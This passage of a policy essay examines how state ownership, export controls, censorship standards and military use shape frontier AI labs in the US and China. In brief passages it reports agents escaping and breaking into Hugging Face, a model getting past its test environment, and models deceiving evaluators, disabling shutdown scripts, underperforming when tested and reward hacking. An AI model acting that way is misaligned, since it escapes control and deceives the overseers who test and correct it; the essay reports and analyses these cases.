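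The US government also has power over the same project because it controls exports of the chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. A lab that rents computing power in the Gulf therefore depends on two governments, and either could interrupt its supply.

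A government can also attach conditions about AI models to leases of public land. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal sites for AI data centres. Developers would have had to pay the full cost, bring their own clean power and cooperate with government evaluations of their models. Trump revoked the order that July, so it is unknown whether labs would have accepted those terms. If they had, the government would have gained some influence over safety testing through the leases.

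Intel is a well-documented case of a government adding conditions to money it had already promised. About $5.7 billion of the payments came from grants that Intel had won under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. Intel's filing describes the new shares as "a condition" of the Commerce Department's willingness to pay. Intel also benefited by getting the money sooner and being released from most of the grant's original obligations. The other $3.2 billion is for a secure chipmaking programme. If Intel doesn't receive all of that money, whatever the reason, the department still gets half of the shares set aside for the unpaid part.

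Promised money gives a government particularly strong leverage because the company has already built its plans around it. The administration has used this method repeatedly, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). Lichtenberg cites a Cato Institute estimate that the government now holds stakes in roughly 20 private companies. In May 2026 it agreed to give nine quantum computing companies about $2 billion in return for shares, though those companies knew the terms before they accepted.

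Loan guarantees create a different kind of dependence, because the government promises to repay the lenders if the borrower can't. The borrower pays less interest, and the government gains a reason to keep it solvent. Altman acknowledged in 2025 that OpenAI had discussed guarantees with officials, but insisted that they were for chip factories and that OpenAI did not want them for its data centres.

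### When the regulator is also an owner

A government that owns part of a lab loses money when it restricts that lab's products. If a delayed release took a tenth off OpenAI's March valuation, a 5 per cent public stake would fall in value by about $4.3 billion. The officials deciding on the delay would work for a president who had promised the public a share of the profits, though they might never look at that figure.

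A government that owns shares in a firm it regulates has a conflict of interest, though not an entirely new one, because it already taxes the firm's profits. The US federal tax on company profits is 21 per cent, which on paper is a bigger interest than a 5 per cent stake. But tax revenue comes from the whole economy, including a lab's competitors, whereas a stake ties the government to particular companies and has a price that anyone can look up. Boasting about the Intel deal, Trump said he "should be a stockbroker". A president who treats the share price as a personal success will find it harder to approve a decision that lowers it.

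A stake in only some labs would also give officials a reason to be stricter with the others. If the government owned part of OpenAI but none of Anthropic, every restriction on Anthropic would look suspicious, even if the evidence for it were sound. Equal stakes in all the leading labs would reduce that problem, but the government would then profit from leniency toward the whole group and might neglect start-ups outside it. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, also objects that the state would have an incentive to keep these companies from failing. Sanders' bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, though a later Congress could pay for one some other way.

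A government can have this conflict of interest without owning shares. According to Paoli, Nvidia and AMD agreed in 2025 to pay the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. The government also decides whether such sales endanger national security, and under the agreement it earns money only if it approves them.

Supporters of public stakes think the benefits are worth the conflict. Altman has argued that a financial stake is the best way to share the gains from AI (The Irish Times, *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake*, 2026). Sanders also wants the public to have a voice, and he says his fund's voting shares would give people "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful developments (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). He expects dividends of about $1,000 per person at first, although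 he concedes that many AI companies aren't profitable. OpenAI itself projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, according to Lichtenberg.

Sharing the gains is the stronger argument for public ownership, but it doesn't require control, since a tax or a non-voting stake could do it. The argument about voice depends on who would cast the public's votes. Under Sanders' bill, a seven-member board appointed by the president with the Senate's approval would cast them. The board would be more accountable than a lab's founders are now, but most of its members might owe their jobs to the same president whose officials decide on releases. A separate fund with non-voting shares in every lab would avoid much of this concentration of power, but it would not give the public the power to say no, which Sanders wants.

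## How does state control change what a lab treats as a safety problem?

Chinese regulators expect a public chatbot to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions, many of them political. The American government's new tests of frontier models measure only hacking ability. Officials in both countries call this work AI safety or security, and Chinese has a single word, *anquan*, for both. A lab under state pressure may therefore do more safety work and still neglect the dangers that most worry its researchers.

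### Four meanings of safety

"Safety" in AI policy can mean any of four things:

- protecting the regime or its message, by keeping a model from producing content that the government dislikes;
- protecting secrets, such as model weights, training methods and military plans;
- preventing misuse, for example by people who want help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon;
- keeping the model under human control, so that it doesn't deceive its testers, resist shutdown or gain access that nobody gave it.

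Work on one safety problem can help with another. For example, a lab that has built a filter for political speech can retrain it to catch bomb-making instructions. But protections against misuse can also get in the way of dealing with a loss of control. In July 2026, escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the safeguards on American frontier models kept them from helping with the investigation, so Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model instead.

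A government rarely has to forbid work on the dangers it cares less about, because its own requirements can draw researchers away from that work. Suppose Tarn, the hypothetical lab, has 20 safety researchers, 12 of whom study whether its models deceive their testers. The interior ministry starts requiring a political-content test before each launch, and each month of delay costs Tarn $10 million. Tarn moves eight of the 12 to the new test, because failing it would stop the launch and a gap in the deception research would not. Another two of the 12 join a classified project for the defence ministry and can no longer publish. Tarn spends as much on safety as before, but its published work on deception has nearly stopped.

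The same pressure could also lead a lab to do more work on a safety problem. If the ministry had required a test for deception, Tarn would have put more people on it, which competition alone might never have led the company to do.

### How a Chinese chatbot gets approval

China's Interim Measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They require registration of public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which includes all typical chatbots. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape* points out that internal company tools, military research and overseas operations fall outside the system. A lab that wants to launch a chatbot goes through roughly these steps:

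1. It works out which procedure applies. A lab that built, fine-tuned or independently deployed its model must make a full filing, while an app that directly uses a model already on file needs only a simpler registration, according to AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*.
2. It screens its training data, then compiles a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and several banks of test questions.
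3. It tests the model and submits the filing to the local office of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).
4. Officials test the model themselves, in several rounds, according to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. The local office forwards the filing to the national regulator for final approval, as Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom* describes.
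5. The service joins a public list and must display its filing number. The whole process usually takes two to five months.

By the end of June 2026, 988 services had completed the full filing and 598 apps had completed the simpler registration.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, specifies the test. It lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight violate "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert the state, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as infringing intellectual property, and seven violate other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

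| What the test covers | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items of each type | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

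The minimum number of test questions for each risk shows what the drafters cared about most. Each risk in the "core values" and discrimination groups needs at least 50, while every other risk needs only 20. The strict refusal test covers only those two groups. The bank of questions that a model must not refuse includes China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a lab can't pass by making its model refuse to discuss China. The easiest way for the model to answer without saying anything forbidden is to repeat the official account.

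Much of the standard would be uncontroversial anywhere. It requires consent for the use of personal data, regular checks for hidden backdoors and a way for users to keep their conversations out of training. But the 31 risks it lists do not include cyberattacks, biological weapons or models that evade their operators' control. DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud company helped draft the standard, alongside a research institute of the police ministry. The translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, were unsure how far officials can enforce the stricter parts given the fierce competition.

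Scholars disagree about whether registration amounts to a licence. Angela Zhang, quoted in ChinaTalk, said lawyers had observed that many firms now only have to register their assessments with a local office. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks regulators came to treat registration more like licensing. Either way, the standard is public and applies to every lab with a public chatbot, so it is closer to regulation than to capture. Much less is known about what officials ask in their own tests.

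### What Chinese models refuse to answer

In the most careful recent measurement, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, generally 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused to answer 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time.

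Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal because users can see when a model has refused. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Someone who has never heard of Liu has no reason to doubt that answer.

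These differences might come from training data rather than rules about the finished model. Decades of censorship have removed many events from the Chinese internet, and state media fill part of the gap. A Nature study described in Fortune (2026) found more than three million relevant Chinese-language documents in one open training dataset. Several Claude and GPT models reproduced distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media between 3 and nearly 10 per cent of the time, although no Chinese regulator had tested them.

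Pan and Xu tried to separate the two explanations. If training data were the main cause, each model should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The gap between Chinese and American models also narrowed considerably on 30 less sensitive topics, so Chinese models weren't simply worse at answering questions. Of the Chinese models tested, ChatGLM refused least, and it was the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect.

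This is good evidence that official requirements matter, but it isn't proof. ChatGLM is a single model, and its academic origins might explain its openness. Pan and Xu say their study doesn't establish cause. They also tested models from 2023 and 2025, so the percentages may not hold for models from late 2026.

### What Chinese labs publish about severe risks

Chinese labs published little about misuse and loss of control until recently. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies from several countries promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published by AI Frontiers, found that none of the Chinese signatories had kept that promise, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy. DeepSeek did not join a second round of commitments. The most detailed Chinese plan came from the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, which published a risk management framework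 in 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The two also published test results.

According to Concordia AI's briefing series *AI Safety in China*, in 2026 ByteDance set up a new safety department and Moonshot restricted the use of its Kimi model for cyberattacks. DeepSeek has addressed reward hacking, in which an AI agent scores well without doing the task properly. Fixing this is commercially useful, since customers don't want an agent that fakes its results, but it is also part of keeping models under control.

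Zhipu, now called Z.ai, went further in August. It restricted the most sensitive hacking features of its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners and delayed the public release of the weights. In eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai conceded that it can't control how people modify the model once the weights are public. The delay gave defenders time to repair their software but didn't make the weights safer after release.

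The results are less encouraging than the announcements. Concordia AI, which monitors models from 15 developers worldwide, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated (*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*). Chinese regulation can't be the whole explanation, because the developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Preventing misuse may be easier, or easier to sell. In August the British AI Security Institute found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got past the limits of its test environment, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

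### Loss of control in official Chinese standards

Official Chinese documents have given more weight to loss of control each year. A framework released under CAC's guidance in September 2024 said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added "preventing loss of control" as a principle. In a commentary quoted by China Daily, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Lab, called this a "major leap" in thinking.

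*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, says that models may deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. It also cites reports of models that disabled their own shutdown scripts, deliberately performed worse when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment into outside systems. AI safety researchers in London or San Francisco would recognise most of this list. But the framework also calls innovation the top priority and counts foreign export controls on chips and software among its safety risks.

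The frameworks aren't binding, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the 2025 version might preview future technical standards, and there has been some movement in that direction. In February 2026 a think tank under the industry ministry added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Companies can volunteer for its assessments and receive a certificate (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). In guidelines on AI agents issued in May, CAC and other agencies told developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour.

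In China, loss of control still has a much lower official priority than political content. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. A standard on AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly. A lab that fails the political test can't legally launch its chatbot, but no known rule stops the launch of a model that deceives its evaluators. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* cites research that found political requirements are increasingly embedded in the technical standards for generative AI.

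The state's interest may therefore lead China's labs to do more to prevent loss of control, but they have to pass the political test first. Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. That seems right for misuse, where labs have begun to change their releases. For loss of control, the official language has so far changed more than the labs' obligations.

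### The American order on "woke AI"

The United States also attaches political conditions to AI models, though far weaker ones. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires agencies to buy language models only if they follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms can lose its contract and have to pay for removing the model.

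The order responded to a real problem. In 2024 Google's Gemini drew racially diverse Nazi soldiers, and any buyer wants a model that gets history right. But the order's examples of bias all concern race and gender, and the officials who judge neutrality work for a politician. A later president could use the same clause against different opinions.

The order applies only to models that the government buys, so an American company may still sell the public a chatbot with any political slant. It sets no test questions or pass rate, and vendors can comply largely by disclosing the instructions and evaluations behind their models. However, labs usually train one model for all their customers, so a condition for federal sales can affect everyone. Anthropic has since reported that Claude scored 94 per cent on the company's own test of political even-handedness, according to Fortune. Ordinary customers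 also complain about biased chatbots, so the order may have had little to do with Anthropic's testing.

Official attention has also moved toward national security. In June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of its testing centre and told it to focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The following month, the White House's AI plan called for deleting references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from the government's voluntary guide to AI risks.

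Part of this change reflects the technology rather than politics. Models became very good at finding software flaws, and an American government of either party would probably have wanted to test for that. Official testing also still covers political content. When the centre evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025, it measured how often they repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, as well as how well they resisted hijacking and misuse.

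The administration's view of loss of control is unclear. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy". Yet after his summit with Xi in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of superintelligence and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, though neither agreed to slow development. China's foreign ministry had dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering", while Xi insisted on human control of AI.

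### Is the state really the cause?

Labs also loosen their safety promises when no government has asked them to. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the development of more capable models if its safety measures weren't ready for them. It dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026, arguing mainly that a pause by one lab would do little good if less careful competitors carried on.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the same month as the Pentagon's ultimatum, but it did so because of competition, and no official is known to have opposed the pause. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to lift two use restrictions, which the company kept despite serious consequences. Government policy may still have mattered indirectly, since a law that bound every lab would have removed much of the reason for dropping the promise.

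Evidence from two Chinese labs doesn't support the idea that state money by itself makes a lab neglect severe risks, though two labs can't settle the matter. Zhipu relied heavily on state money and delayed a release on safety grounds. DeepSeek had no state shareholder when it stayed out of the second round of safety commitments.

To isolate the state's effect, a researcher would have to compare labs that face a new demand with similar labs that don't, before and after the demand begins. Suppose refusals of political questions rise from 10 to 30 per cent at the labs that face the demand, and from 10 to 15 per cent at the others. Changes that affected all the labs, such as new training methods, probably explain five points of the 20-point rise, and the demand explains the other 15.

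Chinese labs are promising subjects for this comparison because China's registration requirement doesn't cover overseas services. A researcher could put the same questions to a lab's registered chatbot and to a version offered only abroad, both built on the same model. If only the domestic version refuses, the rules are the likely reason. If both refuse, the result is harder to interpret, because the lab may have trained the model to pass the Chinese test and exported it unchanged. The comparison would then understate the state's influence.

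Severe risks need a different measure, such as the number of researchers working on AI control, the tests they run and what they publish. Regular assessments could help, such as Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety, among other things. But to show a new rule's effect, the grades would have to cover enough labs before and after it, and the labs would have to keep disclosing as much as they did before.

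### What secrecy does to safety work

Secret government work can make a lab's models much harder to steal. The lab has to vet its staff, keep sensitive models on isolated networks and record who opens which file. Few companies would accept this for commercial reasons alone, because it slows everyone down. Protecting the weights better also helps prevent misuse, since a thief can remove a stolen model's safeguards.

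The same measures shut out people who might notice errors. Academics can't repeat a classified test, foreign testers may never see the model, and a lab's own researchers can't discuss the results with colleagues who lack clearance. Yahoo hid its 2015 email search from its own security team, and an AI lab could make the same mistake by keeping a military version of its model from the people who know how the ordinary version fails.

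Reviewers who work in secret can still be strict, as the early nuclear advisers sometimes were. Strictness depends much more on whether reviewers can contradict the people in charge than on whether their work is public. The American testing centre's recent reporting to the White House makes it harder to trust that its reviewers can do this. In China, military models fall outside the public registry, and researchers who need permission to travel have fewer chances to show their work to foreign colleagues.

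China's Framework 3.0 also criticises closed commercial models because outsiders can't easily audit their safeguards. This is a fair point, though Chinese officials have an interest in making it, since many of China's leading labs publish their weights. Anyone can test a model with open weights, but they can also remove its safeguards.

Much of the secrecy around official testing isn't needed to protect weights or attack methods. A government could keep the test questions and any working exploits classified but publish which models it tested, which dangers it tested for, and the overall results. An outside researcher who found a dangerous ability could then at least tell whether officials had looked for it.

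## How does state control change who gets AI models and what they are used for?

Chinese police buy more facial-recognition software after local protests, and the firms that win their contracts then also develop more products for ordinary businesses. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) used Anthropic's most capable model while the Pentagon, its parent department, was calling the company a security risk. In both cases the government got what it wanted as a customer, without overruling anyone.

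### What police contracts did for Chinese AI firms

The best causal evidence is about facial recognition. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, asked whether this technology helps the Chinese government suppress unrest, and whether the government's purchases help the firms that sell it. They combined three sets of records:

- 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from a global database of news reports;
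- nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 between public security bodies and facial-recognition firms;
- the software that 7,837 facial-recognition firms registered with the government.

One of the contracts, with a police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system covering at least 30 million people.

When unrest in a prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, police purchases of AI rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. This doesn't prove that unrest caused the purchases, because a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for software.

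The researchers therefore used the weather. Suppose people in two similar cities are angry about the same thing on the same day, but a thunderstorm keeps people at home in one city while people protest in the other. The storm has no obvious connection with police budgets, so if police in the dry city buy more software the next quarter, the protest is the likely reason. An algorithm chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures, combined with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. This method gave a larger estimated effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Weather could still affect purchases in other ways, such as by damaging the local economy, but controlling for local income and government revenue barely changed the result.

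The purchases also seem to have helped police curb unrest. In prefectures where the police had already bought one standard deviation more AI, weather that favours protest had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where they had also bought surveillance cameras, the reduction was about half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect. The finding on police AI is less secure than the first result, because police forces choose how much AI to buy and the basic estimate is only just distinguishable from zero.

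The researchers compared each firm's output before and after its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest. Two years after the contract, these firms had produced about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. About five of the additional products were for commercial customers. The firms had not been growing unusually fast beforehand, and they outperformed firms that won other kinds of government contract in the same prefectures. The firms with police contracts also became three times as likely to start exporting, but exports were rare, with only 176 known deals across the whole industry.

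A companion paper, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022), helps explain why. A firm can use police data, or algorithms trained on it, in both police and commercial products, so a police contract can help its commercial work even though its engineers can work on only one product at a time. The paper compared police contracts in prefectures with many surveillance cameras, which provide more data, to those in prefectures with few. Firms with the data-rich contracts produced about two more commercial products over three years. Both groups worked for the police, so political connections are unlikely to explain the difference.

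These findings apply only partly to frontier labs. Facial-recognition firms need street-camera footage, whereas language models learn mostly from text and code that labs can get without the police. The studies also count new products, most of them minor, and provide little evidence on whether state contracts help anyone build a much more capable model. The effect of demand probably does carry over. The firms had strong reasons to want these contracts, so the police got the products they wanted by paying for them. A frontier lab could similarly come to specialise in hacking or intelligence analysis without the state ever taking control of it.

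### The NSA and Mythos

The NSA spies on foreign communications and helps protect military networks. In April, Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model to about 40 organisations and named only 12 of them. Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the NSA was one of the unnamed organisations. Most organisations with access were using the model to look for weaknesses in their own software, and it was unclear at first whether the NSA was using it for anything else.

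In June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency (Ferreira, 2026, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*). In August, *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times report published in the Philadelphia Inquirer, added that officials called the use "experimental". The NSA was testing the military's own defences and looking for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The public accounts are vague about whether the agency has gone beyond finding ways into networks to attacking them.

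Anthropic seems to have supplied the NSA willingly. The Pentagon's ban did not cover the NSA's use, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. Anthropic's two use restrictions concern surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons, not foreign espionage. Elsewhere in the military, officials say they have almost completely replaced Claude, including in Maven, a system that suggests targets for airstrikes in the war with Iran. Other labs now supply the AI for this work.

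By contrast, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos in April, even though Anthropic had briefed it on what the model could do, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Nobody has shown that officials deliberately kept the model from the agency. After a year of cuts by the administration, it may simply have been slow to ask.

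The White House also decided which companies could use Mythos. It rejected Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*. Officials were concerned about security and thought Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors. The concern about computing power suggests a conflict of interest, because new customers would compete with government users for the same capacity. After further talks with officials, Anthropic expanded the programme to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

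### Are Chinese labs less tied to their military?

The Cairo Review argues that there is no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in China's military industry, and contrasts them with Anthropic, which has engineers at the NSA. But in October 2025 Reuters reported that it had seen a dozen tenders from that year in which People's Liberation Army bodies mentioned DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen models. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had also presented a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's technology.

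An American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations, and that its name appeared more than 150 times in the purchasing records of the army and its suppliers. That November, the Financial Times described a White House memo that accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese military to target the United States, which Alibaba denied. Neither news organisation could verify the claims, and American officials have an interest in portraying Chinese labs as part of the military.

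DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a defence contractor can download a model for free, install it on military computers and charge the Chinese army for the work. A tender that mentions DeepSeek therefore doesn't show that the army paid the lab, or that the lab knew about the work. DeepSeek's licence for its V3 model, released in December 2024, forbade military use, but a month later the lab released its R1 model under a standard open-source licence with no such restriction. The earlier ban would have been very hard to enforce against the army anyway.

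The Cairo Review is probably right about the labs, based on the public record. Anthropic has held a top-secret clearance and sent staff to an intelligence agency, and nothing comparable is known about DeepSeek. But the record is much less complete in China, where the most sensitive contracts are secret and a lab that objected to military work would be unlikely to sue. The difference between the labs also matters less for how the models are used, because China's military can use the country's best open models without the labs' help.

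### Surveillance at home

The use of AI by Chinese police is well documented, but most of the evidence concerns cameras and facial recognition rather than language models. Some signs suggest this is changing. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, that had asked ChatGPT to help design tools for monitoring social media.

Democracies use AI surveillance too. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers detail how AI systems can enable authoritarianism* describes a study of six systems in democracies and autocracies. The systems include licence-plate cameras made by the American company Flock Safety and facial-recognition vans used by 13 British police forces. Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, argues that AI policing could push democracies toward authoritarianism, and that courts and lawmakers could still prevent this.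 Americans have more ways to resist than Chinese citizens. For example, some cities have ended their contracts with Flock after residents objected.

Frontier models could make existing surveillance much more powerful. A city's cameras may record millions of licence plates a week, far more than its police can read. A language model could combine those records with phone and payment data and summarise what any driver did that month. There is little public evidence that an American agency has used a frontier model this way on a large scale, though such an intelligence programme would probably be secret.

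The legal limits are also uncertain. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that told national security agencies to change their policies and contracts to adopt AI faster. It also requires them to respect constitutional rights and privacy law. EPIC dismissed this requirement as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). EPIC campaigns for privacy, so its suspicion is predictable, but Anthropic had raised a similar doubt about relying on existing law.

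### What nationality limits do to allies

The June 2026 order against Anthropic's newest models made no exception for allies. When the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned on 22 June that frontier AI could sharply change cyber threats within months, citizens of four of its five members were barred from using Mythos 5.

The order also hurt the NSA, which was supposed to benefit most from American control. Some of its analysts learned on 19 June that they would lose Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The agency's red teams, which find weaknesses in American networks by attacking them with permission, had received the model through Anthropic's partner programme, and Anthropic had withdrawn it from everyone. The NSA may still have had earlier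 versions.

American organisations regained access first, so a power company abroad that had been using Mythos to check its software had to wait longer than an American one, although attackers could exploit the same flaws in both companies' software. The order also shut out foreign engineers at American companies, whatever their work.

Foreign customers now have to consider that they could lose access to an American model without notice. The New York Times reported that cutting off foreign access could drive Europeans to Chinese models, and an article in the Cairo Review said open Chinese models have gained an advantage in "predictability of access". Nobody has yet measured whether customers are switching. Chinese models also have drawbacks, including false answers about politics, and American experts think they are up to six months behind. A cautious European company might continue using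 Claude and keep a downloaded Chinese model as a backup. Anthropic would then keep the customer, but Washington would have less leverage.

### Why Beijing has favoured open weights

Beijing limits where its AI researchers can travel but has let labs publish their models for anyone in the world to use. Companies started doing this because publishing weights was a cheap way for little-known labs to win users and recruits, and officials then made it policy. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which aims to spread AI throughout the economy, encouraged universities to count open-source contributions towards students' degrees. The government also wants central state-owned companies to cooperate more on open-source AI.

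Open release serves several of Beijing's aims. Factories, hospitals and local governments can adapt a free model without depending on an American supplier. Foreign users run the model on their own chips, which helps because China can't buy enough of the best ones. Open release also gives China influence abroad, especially when access to American models looks unreliable.

Once a Chinese lab releases a model openly and thousands of people have downloaded it, Beijing can't recall it. This loss of control becomes more dangerous as models improve. A Chinese model that was excellent at finding software flaws would help the NSA as well as the Chinese army, and criminals could use it against Chinese banks. Labs with shareholders to satisfy may also decide to sell their best models instead of giving them away.

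Z.ai's delayed release and the export controls proposed in October are recent signs of tighter limits, but the registration of open releases by DeepSeek and MiniMax looks more like a permit system than a ban. Beijing will most likely keep allowing ordinary open models and restrict the few most useful for hacking or weapons.

Washington's new review process also leaves a gap, because it exempts open models, including many Chinese ones. A senior executive at a company briefed on the policy told the New York Times that this made no sense, because open models can be just as dangerous. The exemption reflects a practical limit, since American officials can't make a Chinese lab submit its model for review. But it also means the strictest checks apply to closed models, which a company could still withdraw after release.

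### Slower release, faster use

State control can delay a model's release to the public and speed up its use by the military. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up the voluntary review before release. In a memorandum of 5 June, he told military and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models "without delay", according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

| Decision in 2026 | Effect on access | Effect on testing time |
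|---|---|---|
| White House opposes wider access to Mythos | About 70 companies wait | Those companies have less time to find flaws in their own software |
| Voluntary review | Trusted partners wait up to 30 days | Government testers have more time |
| Export order on Mythos 5 | All users lose the model | Anthropic has more time to improve safeguards, but the NSA's red teams have less time with the model |
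| Memorandum on military adoption | The military gets models sooner | Agencies have less time, unless they tested the model before release |

The two policies are compatible if officials use the review to test a model and adopt it only afterwards. A Pentagon official told the New York Times that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. That would be reckless unless a month of careful testing came first, and outsiders can't tell whether it did. A 30-day review would probably catch a flaw that takes three weeks of use to appear before the model launched. With only four days of testing, soldiers or analysts would find it during their work.

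The NSA's role makes this harder to judge. Its director sets the threshold for the review, and its analysts want the most capable hacking models for themselves. The agency therefore has good reason to test a model's abilities thoroughly, but less reason to recommend a long delay before it can use the model itself.

China has a similar split. Military research is exempt from the approval process that delays public chatbots. The army may run strict tests of its own, but it doesn't publish them.

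The American memorandum also bars vendors from disabling AI systems that the military depends on. Commanders need that assurance, since a model that stopped working during an operation could get people killed. But if a lab finds a serious fault after delivery that testers missed, it can no longer withdraw the model on its own, so the faulty model may stay in use until the military agrees to replace it.

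## Would state control make frontier AI safer?

Government help would almost certainly make model weights harder to steal. The other safety benefits of state control are less certain, because they depend on how foreign rivals react and on what the government does with its new power. Most of the debate concerns an extreme case, in which a government merges the leading labs into one project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. The arguments also apply, less strongly, to the weaker controls of 2026, which move only some decisions from the labs to the government.

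### Protecting the weights

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for a government AI project in 2024 largely because of the danger of theft. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that an American lab's caution would be worthless if China could steal its model, because China would then decide how carefully to use it. He thought no private company could keep out Chinese intelligence on its own. He said adequate security would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring of researchers, limits on their freedom to leave, and government protection of the data centres.

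*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that the research organisation RAND reached a similar conclusion, finding that it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing weights without government help. RAND grades AI security on a five-level scale. In September 2024, Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) that no company had reached level three, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Some labs have probably improved since, but protection against a foreign state requires level four or five.

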